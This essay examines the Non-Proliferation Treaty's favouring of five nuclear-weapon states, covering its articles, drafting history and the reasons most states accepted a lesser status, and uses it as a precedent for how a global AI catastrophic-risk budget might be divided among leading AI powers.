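# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states as a precedent for favouring today's leading AI powers

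## What did the treaty give five states, and what would an AI risk allowance give?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It let five "nuclear-weapon states" (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) join and keep their weapons. Every other member is a "non-nuclear-weapon state" and has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

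Some recent proposals would set a numerical limit on the catastrophic risk that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may create. If such a limit ever covered the whole world, somebody would have to divide it up, and the states that already lead in AI would have obvious reasons to ask for most of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the natural precedent, because it gave legal recognition to a few states' head start in nuclear weapons and nearly all the others signed it.

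### The treaty, article by article

Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. None of the treaty's eleven articles expressly grants the five a right to their arsenals. They are privileged because the ban on making the weapons applies only to the other states. The treaty also sets no limit on how many warheads each of the five may hold.

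Article III also requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how this works. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material and keep the facilities under surveillance. To find secret sites, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own, more limited, analysis. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but it does bar every party, including them, from supplying nuclear material, or the specialized equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

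In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got promises. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, and obliges those able to help others with it to do so. Article V promises cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers of the 1960s hoped to use for excavation. Under Article VI, every party, not only the five, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article requires only negotiation and gives no deadline, and members have argued over it ever since. Summaries often make it sound stronger. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, for instance, says the five committed themselves to pursue general and complete disarmament.

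The treaty separates its two classes of state with a definition in Article IX, among the rules on signature and ratification. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

That test is purely historical. It names no country, but the list was complete before the treaty opened for signature and could never grow. A state that first exploded a bomb on 2 January 1967, or does so in 2067, remains a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Neither good conduct nor need affects a state's status. Read literally, the definition would even keep a country that scrapped its last warhead in the privileged class, since it would still have exploded a device before the cutoff date.

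Changing the definition would take an amendment, and Article VIII makes that very hard. A majority of all parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would add another state to the group.

Leaving the treaty is easier, because Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must explain its decision to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, after which the parties were to choose between a fixed extension and an indefinite one. They chose the indefinite one on 11 May 1995, so the unequal statuses now have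 no end date. Whether the five may keep their weapons for just as long is disputed. An early draft at the 2026 Review Conference, the meeting at which parties assess how the treaty is working, included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The principle had been removed by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

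### Five recognized states, nine armed ones

The United Nations counts 191 parties to the treaty. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* notes that these include the Holy See and Palestine, which are not UN members. Of the 193 UN members, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined.

It also includes North Korea, whose membership is doubtful. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the other parties still disagree about its status, according to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The Arms Control Association gives 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea. In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy declared that the treaty did not bind his country, as CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026) reported. Iran was still a party in late November 2026. The chairman of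 its parliament's national-security committee had by then said that withdrawal bills were on file and that parliament would act quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

"Nuclear-weapon state" is a legal label, and it no longer matches the list of states that have the weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine nuclear-armed states: the recognized five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The label does not depend on arsenal size, so North Korea, which SIPRI credits with perhaps 60 warheads, would be no closer to recognition if it matched China's total of around 620.

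India, Pakistan and Israel could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. They would have to give up their arsenals and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, as NTI's *NPT Tutorial* points out. One country, South Africa, has done this, renouncing its nuclear weapons and joining in 1991.

### A budget for catastrophe

The AI half of the comparison is hypothetical, so its terms need more care. Engineers speak of a "risk budget" when they fix the total risk that a system may carry and divide it among the parts. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continuous monitoring of AI systems, does this with datasets, hardware and models:

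$$B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}$$

A system is acceptable if its estimated risk $R$ stays at or below a risk budget $B$. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies this idea to a developer, which may "spend" risk up to its tolerance. A company that prioritizes coding ability might use a larger part of its risk budget on coding and accept the cyberattack risk that comes with it.

An AI risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe that the world's AI development is allowed to create in a given period. A risk allowance is one state's or developer's share of that budget. No state or international body has adopted either.

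Some existing proposals resemble an AI risk allowance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system must not be able to do, with risk thresholds, which directly state how much risk is too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a risk threshold set at 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors as judges. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes this example as a starting point.

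A cap on each company's risk can allow a much higher total risk for the world. Gan treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so one company running at the cap of 0.01 per month accumulates a hazard of $H = 0.12$ over a year. Its yearly risk is $1 - e^{-H}$, or roughly 11 percent. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post against judging each developer's risk in isolation, puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten, depending on how one counts. If all of them ran at the cap and their hazards added, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be about 30 percent with three companies and 70 percent with ten.

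The simple sum may even be too kind. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* observes that people could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more harm than either allows alone. It also warns that companies may each accept a small increase in risk as tolerable while the increases accumulate. A world budget deals with accumulation by starting from the other end. First choose the highest acceptable probability $P$ for the period, then share out the cumulative hazard that it permits:

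$$H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n \leq -\ln(1-P)$$

Each $H_i$ is one holder's allowance. The formula is silent on how large each should be, and that is the political question.

*Risk contracts*, an early sketch of such a system posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed tradeable permits for global risk, modelled on carbon dioxide permits. It suggested an initial allowance of $10^{-15}$ for every human alive in 2016, or roughly seven chances in a million in total. Equal shares per person would give the largest national allowances to India and China, so the scheme would favour populous countries rather than today's leading AI powers, although China is both.

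One commenter objected that the scheme subtracts probabilities instead of multiplying them. Playing Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered revolver would use up 7/6 of the budget, which implies more than certain death, but the real chance of dying is about 72 percent. The author replied that the error is negligible for small probabilities. Adding hazards instead of probabilities removes the error. Each pull then counts as $-\ln(5/6)$, or about 0.18, and the total for seven pulls converts to exactly the right probability. The commenter also argued that surviving a risk ought to restore the budget. Setting the ceiling for a fixed period partly addresses this, though someone still has to choose the period.

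The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because nobody can directly measure the probability of a world catastrophe. *Risk contracts* argues that reliable upper bounds would be enough. A commenter pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk. AI companies have made little progress on the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company safety policy it assessed below 25 percent on defining risk tolerance, often because the thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

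The nuclear analogy is weakest here. The treaty's test was whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which is easy to establish. Whether an AI developer had stayed within its risk allowance would depend on an estimate that the developer would have every reason to dispute.

### Ways to favour whoever is ahead

An incumbent is a state that already leads in a technology when others make the rule for it. A latecomer is a state that reaches the relevant capability after the cut-off date, the day by which a state must have done something to qualify for a privileged status. In AI, the gap between them may be small. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a cut-off date could turn a lead of less than a year into a permanent difference in status.

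A rule could favour incumbents by exclusivity, letting only them do the dangerous work and giving everyone else an allowance of zero. It could favour them by size, giving every state some allowance but the leaders larger ones. In climate negotiations, a version of this is called grandfathering, in which those who emitted most in the past receive the largest permits. Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web page, lists grandfathering among the models for dividing AI risk. Or the rule could favour incumbents by date, giving privileges only to states that had passed some threshold by a given day.

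Neither exclusive rights nor unequal shares have to be tied to a fixed date. A licence for dangerous work could be exclusive but still open to any newcomer that passed a safety test. Unequal shares could be recalculated every few years, so that a lead counted only while it lasted. The NPT ties exclusivity to a date and has no shares, so it is a much closer precedent for a closed club of licensed AI powers than for a system in which everyone gets something and the leaders get more.

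Leading states can also gain by running the system. Under the treaty, each of the five can block amendments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement to prevent premature superintelligence, centred on a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability, so the two states would gain authority more than permission to keep advancing.

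### Legitimacy and stability

"Legitimacy" has two meanings that are easily confused. Legitimacy as belief means that the states under a rule think it deserves their obedience, while legitimacy as justification is the moral question of whether it does, whatever they think. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal from the treaty under Article X, citing grounds that included attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and "structural discrimination" (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Their call is evidence of what they believe about the treaty, but it doesn't settle whether the treaty is unjust.

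Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, warns that new deployments and modernized arsenals will probably "further undermine the legitimacy" of the NPT. He seems to mean belief in the treaty's legitimacy, since he expects its members to find it harder to act together.

A state may also comply without any such belief, because it fears sanctions or wants help with its reactors, so stability is a separate matter. An arrangement is stable if its members keep preferring compliance to defiance or exit and outsiders cannot defeat its purpose. It can be stable even when its members quarrel. The 2026 Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is not due until 2031, but the legal obligations remain, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded the press afterwards.

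The condition about outsiders would matter more for an AI risk budget. If India or Pakistan builds another warhead, no NPT member has broken its promise, and the treaty can still restrain its members. But a world risk budget is a single total that includes the risk from outsiders. One developer outside the agreement with a hazard of 1 percent a month would by itself bring the yearly probability of catastrophe to about 11 percent, however the members divided their allowances.

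## How was the line drawn at 1 January 1967?

The distinction between states with and without nuclear weapons predates the 1967 cutoff by about five years. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the information needed to make them, and states without such weapons would not make or acquire any. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an internal history since declassified, describes this resolution as the starting point of the later negotiations.

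The Irish text referred to states "at present possessing" nuclear weapons. In 1961 that meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and nobody needed a more precise definition. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts that after China tested a bomb in October 1964, governments began to worry that India and Japan might follow. A treaty would now have to set a cutoff for which states counted as nuclear powers.

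The terms of the bargain came from resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 19 November 1965. Shaker, who attended the treaty talks as an Egyptian delegate, builds his history of them, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), around the resolution's five principles. The treaty should have no loopholes for nuclear or non-nuclear powers, contain an "acceptable balance" of responsibilities and obligations between the two groups, be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons.

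By using the word "acceptable", which is weaker than "equal", the Assembly had conceded that the two groups would carry different duties, but it left open what would make the difference tolerable. It had also conceded that the nuclear powers would write the first draft. Two weeks earlier, a delegate had argued in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965) that the treaty would have to rest from the outset on agreement between the nuclear powers, with due consideration for everyone else's views.

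Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The Acronym Institute describes the final text as largely the product of their bilateral talks. The committee had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned states, among them India, Brazil, Mexico, Sweden and Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic). France and China, two of the five states that the treaty would privilege, took no part in drafting it. France stayed away because President de Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise. China was not invited and said it would not take part anyway.

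### Germany first

For several years the two chairmen argued more about West Germany than about where the list should end. Washington wanted to keep the option of a multilateral force, a NATO nuclear force owned jointly by the allies. Moscow believed this would give West Germany access to the bomb. The American negotiators therefore had to bargain with Moscow and their own allies at once, and PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) describes every American position as a compromise between the two.

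By the autumn of 1966, the plan for a NATO multilateral nuclear force had effectively been abandoned. The drafters found wording that barred the nuclear powers from transferring weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which let the United States avoid naming alliances.

Bonn's worry about rank could also count in favour of a closed list. In 1964 the US arms control agency warned that if India, Israel or Sweden started to build bombs, West Germany would feel that it had accepted second-class status by settling for a share in a NATO force. A closed list insulted the states outside it, but it also assured each of them that its neighbours and rivals would stay outside too.

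### Finding a test that nobody could still pass

The definition itself went through several versions, which Shaker and the U.S. Department of State history record.

| Draft | What made a state "nuclear" | By what date |
|---|---|---|
| American, August 1965 | independent power to use nuclear weapons | left blank |
| Soviet, September 1965 | possessing nuclear weapons | none |
| American, March 1966 | controlling nuclear weapons | left blank |
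| Soviet, April 1967 | having produced a nuclear weapon or explosive | the day the treaty opened for signature |
| Joint text, August 1967 | having manufactured and exploded a device | before 1 January 1967 |

Britain's delegate objected to the word "possessing" for two reasons. Without a base date, a state could delay ratification until it had built a bomb and then join as a nuclear power. The word would also cover a state that merely had custody of another state's weapons.

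The Soviet draft of April 1967 set a base date that was still in the future. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so under that draft a government close to completing a bomb would have had fourteen months to finish. The August text removed the incentive to hurry because its date had already passed. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, confirms in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the chairmen wanted to stop a state that built nuclear weapons later, even after the treaty was in force, from joining the privileged class.

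Why they chose 1 January is less clear. Any date between China's first test, in October 1964, and the publication of the draft would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. With an earlier date, China could have joined only by disarming. Moscow and Washington did not expect China to sign, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had said in 1963 that a treaty would be worthwhile without China or France. But counting China as nuclear had little downside for the drafters and left it a way to join, and this is probably the best explanation for including it.

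Requiring an explosion was practical because outsiders can usually detect a nuclear test. In April 1967, D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, proposed defining a nuclear-weapon state by its decision to build or acquire a nuclear explosive. That was closer to what people feared, but governments don't announce such decisions. Requiring a test also excluded any country with an untested bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates Israel's secret ability to build a device to about 1967. Under the Soviet wording of that April, Israel might therefore have had a claim to nuclear-weapon status if it had produced one in time.

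In theory, a state that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could still have revealed it later and claimed nuclear-weapon-state status. For this reason, one delegate referred to the five as the only states "known" to have qualified.

The date mattered most for India. In July 1966 Pakistan accused India of planning an underground test before its February 1967 elections and of intending to call the explosion peaceful. India denied this, and the Americans had no evidence for it. Under the August text, no explosion after 1 January 1967 could make India a recognized nuclear-weapon state, whatever India called it. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the American arms control agency, confirmed this reading to the US Senate. India exploded a device in 1974 and stayed outside the treaty.

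The first American draft of the treaty divided the world into "nuclear" and "non-nuclear" states. India objected that countries with large civilian nuclear programmes were hardly non-nuclear, so the Americans changed the terms to "nuclear-weapon" and "non-nuclear-weapon" states. India has refused the second label ever since.

Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden, thought two classes were too few. She counted four: the superpowers, other states with some nuclear weapons, states able to build them, and states clearly unable to. She doubted that one treaty could fit such different situations. The drafters ignored these differences, so Sweden, whose military planners had asked for a bomb, made the same promise as countries without a reactor. Most members could not have had nuclear weapons soon anyway, but for Sweden and India the promise would have ended a real option.

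The Americans saw one way for another state to acquire the status. They told their allies that a federated Europe could inherit it from a member such as Britain or France, provided that the federation controlled its own defence and foreign policy. The Soviet delegation replied that it would not be bound by any unilateral interpretation.

### What the others asked for

On 24 August 1967 the chairmen presented what the United Nations yearbook calls "identical but separate" drafts. The drafts left the safeguards article blank and had no article on disarmament. The other states now had a specific text to negotiate over, and the chairmen revised it on 18 January and 11 March 1968, and again during the General Assembly's debate that spring.

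**Disarmament.** In March 1966, Egypt asked for a legal obligation on the nuclear powers to stop the arms race and to reduce and eliminate their nuclear stocks. The August 1967 draft offered only declarations of intent in the preamble. Jorge Castañeda of Mexico then proposed an article on disarmament in September 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) attributes the proposal to a fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

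Over two years, a demand that certain states disarm became an undertaking by every party to negotiate on disarmament. Castañeda's version already required the nuclear powers only to negotiate, quickly and in good faith, on a list of measures that included destroying all existing stockpiles. The chairmen kept the duty to negotiate but cut the list, arguing that naming measures could put the whole treaty at risk. They also extended the duty from the nuclear powers to every party.

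Sweden won back a little in February 1968, when its amendments added the words "at an early date" and made the article refer specifically to nuclear disarmament. It also obtained a reference to ending all nuclear tests, but only as an intention in the preamble. Romania wanted concrete reductions within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting that March. As late as 31 May, a Soviet diplomat sounded out the Americans about mentioning the elimination of stockpiles. They objected, and the Soviet Union dropped the idea.

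India got the least of what it wanted. A draft it circulated among the non-aligned states in 1966 would have ended the production of bomb material, obliged the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals and placed every country's nuclear facilities under inspection. The treaty required none of these measures. Japan had asked only for a clear statement that the nuclear powers intended to make efforts towards disarmament, and the final version of the article went slightly further.

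In May 1967, the Soviet delegation proposed an article on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, preferred to save it as a later concession. He thought it would be better for the non-nuclear states to argue about peaceful uses than to attack compulsory inspections. This suggests that at least one of the treaty's benefits was first treated as a bargaining chip and only later as a principle.

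Besides help with reactors, Brazil and India insisted on keeping the right to build nuclear explosives for digging canals and similar work. India's delegate compared his country to Switzerland, which did not make cars but would hardly sign away the right to make them. The Americans answered that any peaceful nuclear explosive could also serve as a bomb. Only India was sympathetic to Brazil's amendments. Mexico instead drafted a promise that the nuclear powers would provide such explosions cheaply as a service. The chairmen moved that promise from the preamble into Article V, which made it a duty. They also moved Mexico's clause on regional nuclear-free zones out of the preamble, and it became Article VII.

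West Germany and Italy belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, which ran its own inspections and did not want the IAEA intruding. Moscow distrusted Euratom because all its members were in NATO. The dispute took most of 1967 to settle. The treaty allows states to make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let the Europeans deal with it as a group. The nuclear-weapon states remained exempt from inspections. Fisher had told the committee in 1966 that inspecting their civilian plants would not be useful unless they also agreed to stop producing material for weapons.

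The early drafts of the treaty would have bound members permanently. In 1965 Amintore Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, had suggested that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb only for a fixed time and watch what the nuclear powers did during that time. In October 1967 Italy proposed that the treaty renew automatically after a set number of years, except for members that had given six months' notice. Italy and West Germany got an initial term of twenty-five years, set out in Article X, but members could not opt out individually when it ended, because the parties were to decide on any extension together.

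These concessions brought some governments closer to the treaty. President Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty", although early in 1967, according to the Wilson Center, American intelligence analysts had wondered whether Bonn was trying to kill it without taking the blame. India wanted a security guarantee, which the text did not contain. Its foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told Foster in April 1967 that his country could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations had finished debating. The nuclear powers dealt with security guarantees outside the treaty, in Security Council resolution 255 of June 1968.

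There is disagreement about how far India's complaint of discrimination explains its refusal to join the treaty. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from an Indian defence institute, concludes from the archives that India's talk of disarmament masked its pursuit of national interest. American records support this view, since they show Indira Gandhi telling the Americans that she had to keep the nuclear option open because China and Pakistan were next door. Even if India wanted a bomb, its complaint that the treaty was unequal could still be right.

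### The vote, the two absentees and the veto

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association. None of the four was close to building a bomb. France, Brazil and Argentina abstained, and Israel voted in favour but has never joined, so the vote was a poor guide to which of the states that mattered most would sign.

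Oddly, France objected to its own privilege. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a note from the French embassy in Washington complaining that the treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" and brings no progress on disarmament. India, which the treaty did not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, was making much the same complaint. China had made clear by 1963 that it would sign no agreement of this kind. France and China both joined in 1992, twenty-four years after the treaty opened for signature. They still qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the definition in Article IX, so they kept their arsenals.

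By then the line was almost impossible to move, which was also deliberate. Many non-nuclear states had protested against giving the nuclear powers a veto on amendments. In April 1967 the Americans proposed dropping the veto, so that a simple majority of the parties could change the treaty, though only for the states that ratified the change. The Soviet delegates refused, asking what would happen if a majority voted to allow a NATO nuclear force, or peaceful nuclear explosives for non-nuclear states. The veto stayed, but Romania secured the other half of the American proposal, that an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

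Three nuclear-weapon states held that veto for the treaty's first twenty-two years. France and China, which had not helped to write the definition, acquired the veto in 1992.

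## Why did most states accept a lesser status?

The treaty's membership roughly doubled in its early years, from 46 states to 91 by 1975, according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine *Asterisk*. Almost all of these states joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. Promising not to acquire nuclear weapons was easy for a country with no reactor and no dangerous enemy. It was harder for West Germany, Japan or Sweden, which had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb, so their decisions need more explaining.

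### The spread that people expected

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (quoted in Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-35*). A month earlier, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. McNamara thought many more could follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

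| McNamara's eight | Nuclear weapons | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| China | first test in 1964 | 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | secretly built a bomb around 1967 | never |
| India | exploded a device in 1974 | never |
| South Africa | built six, later dismantled them | 1991 |
| Sweden | none | 1970 |
| Australia | none | 1973 |
| West Germany | none | 1975 |
| Japan | none | 1976 |

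Half of the eight states on McNamara's list eventually built a bomb, though only China and Israel did so by his date of 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, built one later. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

The difference between the forecasts and what happened may not be due to the treaty, because we can't tell from a forecast what would have happened without it. Kennedy was describing a world in which American policy failed ("unless we are successful", he said), and that policy included much more than a treaty. Most forecasters of the time also assumed that any state able to build a bomb would do so, and they may have overestimated how many governments wanted one.

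Tom Sauer, one of the reviewers in Craig and colleagues, suggests that Kennedy may have exaggerated for domestic political reasons. Sauer points out that there were five or six nuclear-armed states before the treaty and four or five more have appeared since, so if every new one is a problem, the treaty has failed. Gibbons replies that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons in some way and only nine have them now. Neither count settles whether the treaty worked, because neither shows what these governments would have done without it.

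The table is ambiguous for the same reason. None of the four states that built a bomb belonged to the treaty at the time, and the four that never built one all joined. We would see this pattern if membership restrained governments, but also if only governments that had already decided against the bomb were willing to join.

### What a state got for its promise

**Few states wanted the bomb.** Robichaud thinks that the vast majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. If about 30 states ever explored the option, about 160 of today's members never did. They gave up little by accepting a lesser status, and the treaty subjected their neighbours to inspections. This probably explains why most members joined.

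This explanation works less well for the states that could have built a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet his navy was then working in secret on uranium enrichment, and Brazil didn't join the treaty until 1998, so seeing no use for a bomb was not always enough to make a government give up the right to one.

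**Fear of armed neighbours.** Suppose that each of $n$ neighbouring states would gain $b$ from having a bomb, after paying for it, and would lose $h$ for every neighbour that had one. If $b$ is above zero, each state does better by building, whatever the others do. But if they all build, each ends up with

$$b - (n-1)h$$

With four states, $b = 3$ and $h = 2$, every state ends up with −3, whereas each would get zero if none built the bomb. An agreement to renounce it would therefore benefit all four. Each would still be tempted to cheat, since a lone builder gets 3, so the agreement needs inspections and a penalty for cheating.

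If governments acted on this reasoning, rivals should have joined at about the same time, and several did. Tanzania and Zambia, which had voted against the treaty in 1968, joined in the same year as South Africa. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and joined in 1995 and 1998. Pakistan and India have both stayed outside. Egypt does not fit this pattern, because it ratified in 1981 although Israel remained outside.

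Kaplow (2014) adds some statistical support. Using data on violations of the non-proliferation rules, he found that a state's compliance depends on the regime's track record among its members, as we should expect if governments restrain themselves partly because others do. But he tested how states behave under the rules, not why they originally accepted them.

According to Robichaud, states that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up their own nuclear ambitions in exchange. Japan, a US ally, also used its nuclear restraint to bargain for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018).

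An American guarantee helps explain how West Germany and Japan could go without nuclear weapons. It doesn't explain why they joined the treaty five or six years after Sweden, which had no such guarantee, or why many non-aligned states joined when no superpower had promised to defend them.

The best evidence that states accepted a lesser status to secure civil nuclear technology comes from Japan. Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in Craig and colleagues, notes that the United States and Canada implied that Japan might lose its nuclear supplies if it didn't ratify. The threat was serious because Japan already depended on imported fuel and equipment.

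But in the 1970s a state could buy nuclear technology without joining the treaty, which required safeguards on the material supplied but not that the buyer be a member. In June 1975, less than two months after West Germany ratified, Brazil arranged to buy reactors and enrichment technology from it while still refusing to sign. The prospect of civil technology may have made joining more attractive, but it can't have been decisive for a state that could buy the technology without joining.

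Gibbons found little evidence that the nuclear-weapon states' promises to disarm led more states to join, but also writes that many governments, when they joined, thought the five would have their weapons only temporarily. Both can be true if governments hoped for disarmament but would have signed without the promises. In that case they accepted the lesser status for other reasons, and could still feel cheated later.

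### A bargain for most states and coercion for a few

Scholars usually describe the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, collect four scholars' assessments of this argument.

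The model assumes that most governments prefer a world with few nuclear-armed states to one with many, and will do without the bomb if others do, but that a few want it regardless. If those few got it, their neighbours would lose much of their reason to go without it, and a treaty that relied on goodwill would start to break down.

Somebody therefore has to coerce the determined few, which Coe and Vaynman's reviewers call "spoilers". The superpowers have the means, but coercion is expensive and can cost them friends. A crude sketch, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's game, shows the limit. If there are $s$ spoilers, each costs $k$ to coerce, and preventing the spread of the bomb is worth $V$ to the superpowers, they will enforce the treaty only if

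$$s \times k \leq V$$

The superpowers can act as a cartel only because most other states go along with the treaty willingly. The cartel might hold against five spoilers, but almost certainly not against fifty. The willing states go along partly because they expect the superpowers to stop the spoilers.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to act together, and sharing the burden was only part of the reason. If Washington had forced an ally to give up its nuclear programme while Moscow let one of its own allies build a bomb, Washington would have angered a friend and faced a new nuclear-armed opponent. Moscow could also have offered protection to the state Washington was punishing. Each superpower would restrain its clients only if it expected the other to do the same. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised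 it, and cooperated at the expense of other states.

The two superpowers could have colluded earlier, in the 1950s. Coe and Vaynman argue that they didn't because, until well into the 1960s, each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. France and China then became more troublesome allies once they had nuclear weapons, which led the superpowers to conclude that more such allies would be worse.

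In Coe and Vaynman's model, states that don't want the bomb, or that mainly want to keep it from their rivals, should join early and with little pressure. Spoilers should join late, under pressure from both superpowers, including the one they are friendly with. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and report that the data support these predictions.

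Leopoldo Nuti, a historian among the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, doubts the part about France and China. He thinks Moscow's main worry was Germany all along, and that the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and thought a bomb in India or Pakistan would not cause serious international tension.

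That remark is a problem for the model because it suggests the superpowers cared about some spoilers and not others. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". India and Pakistan therefore had little reason to rely on the superpowers to keep the other from getting nuclear weapons.

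The superpowers did collude, but selectively. The case for collusion is most convincing for Europe, where both had the strongest reasons to enforce the treaty. Julia Macdonald points out that the model assumes two superpowers, and asks whether China will want to cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, says non-proliferation cooperation between the superpowers has faltered in recent years.

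### Washington's tools

Gibbons gives the United States a much larger role than the Soviet Union. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) she tries to explain when and how states joined the treaty and its later additions. Her main variable is how "embedded" a state was in the American-led order, meaning roughly how many interests and values it shared with Washington. She classes states as highly, moderately or weakly embedded, or as antagonistic.

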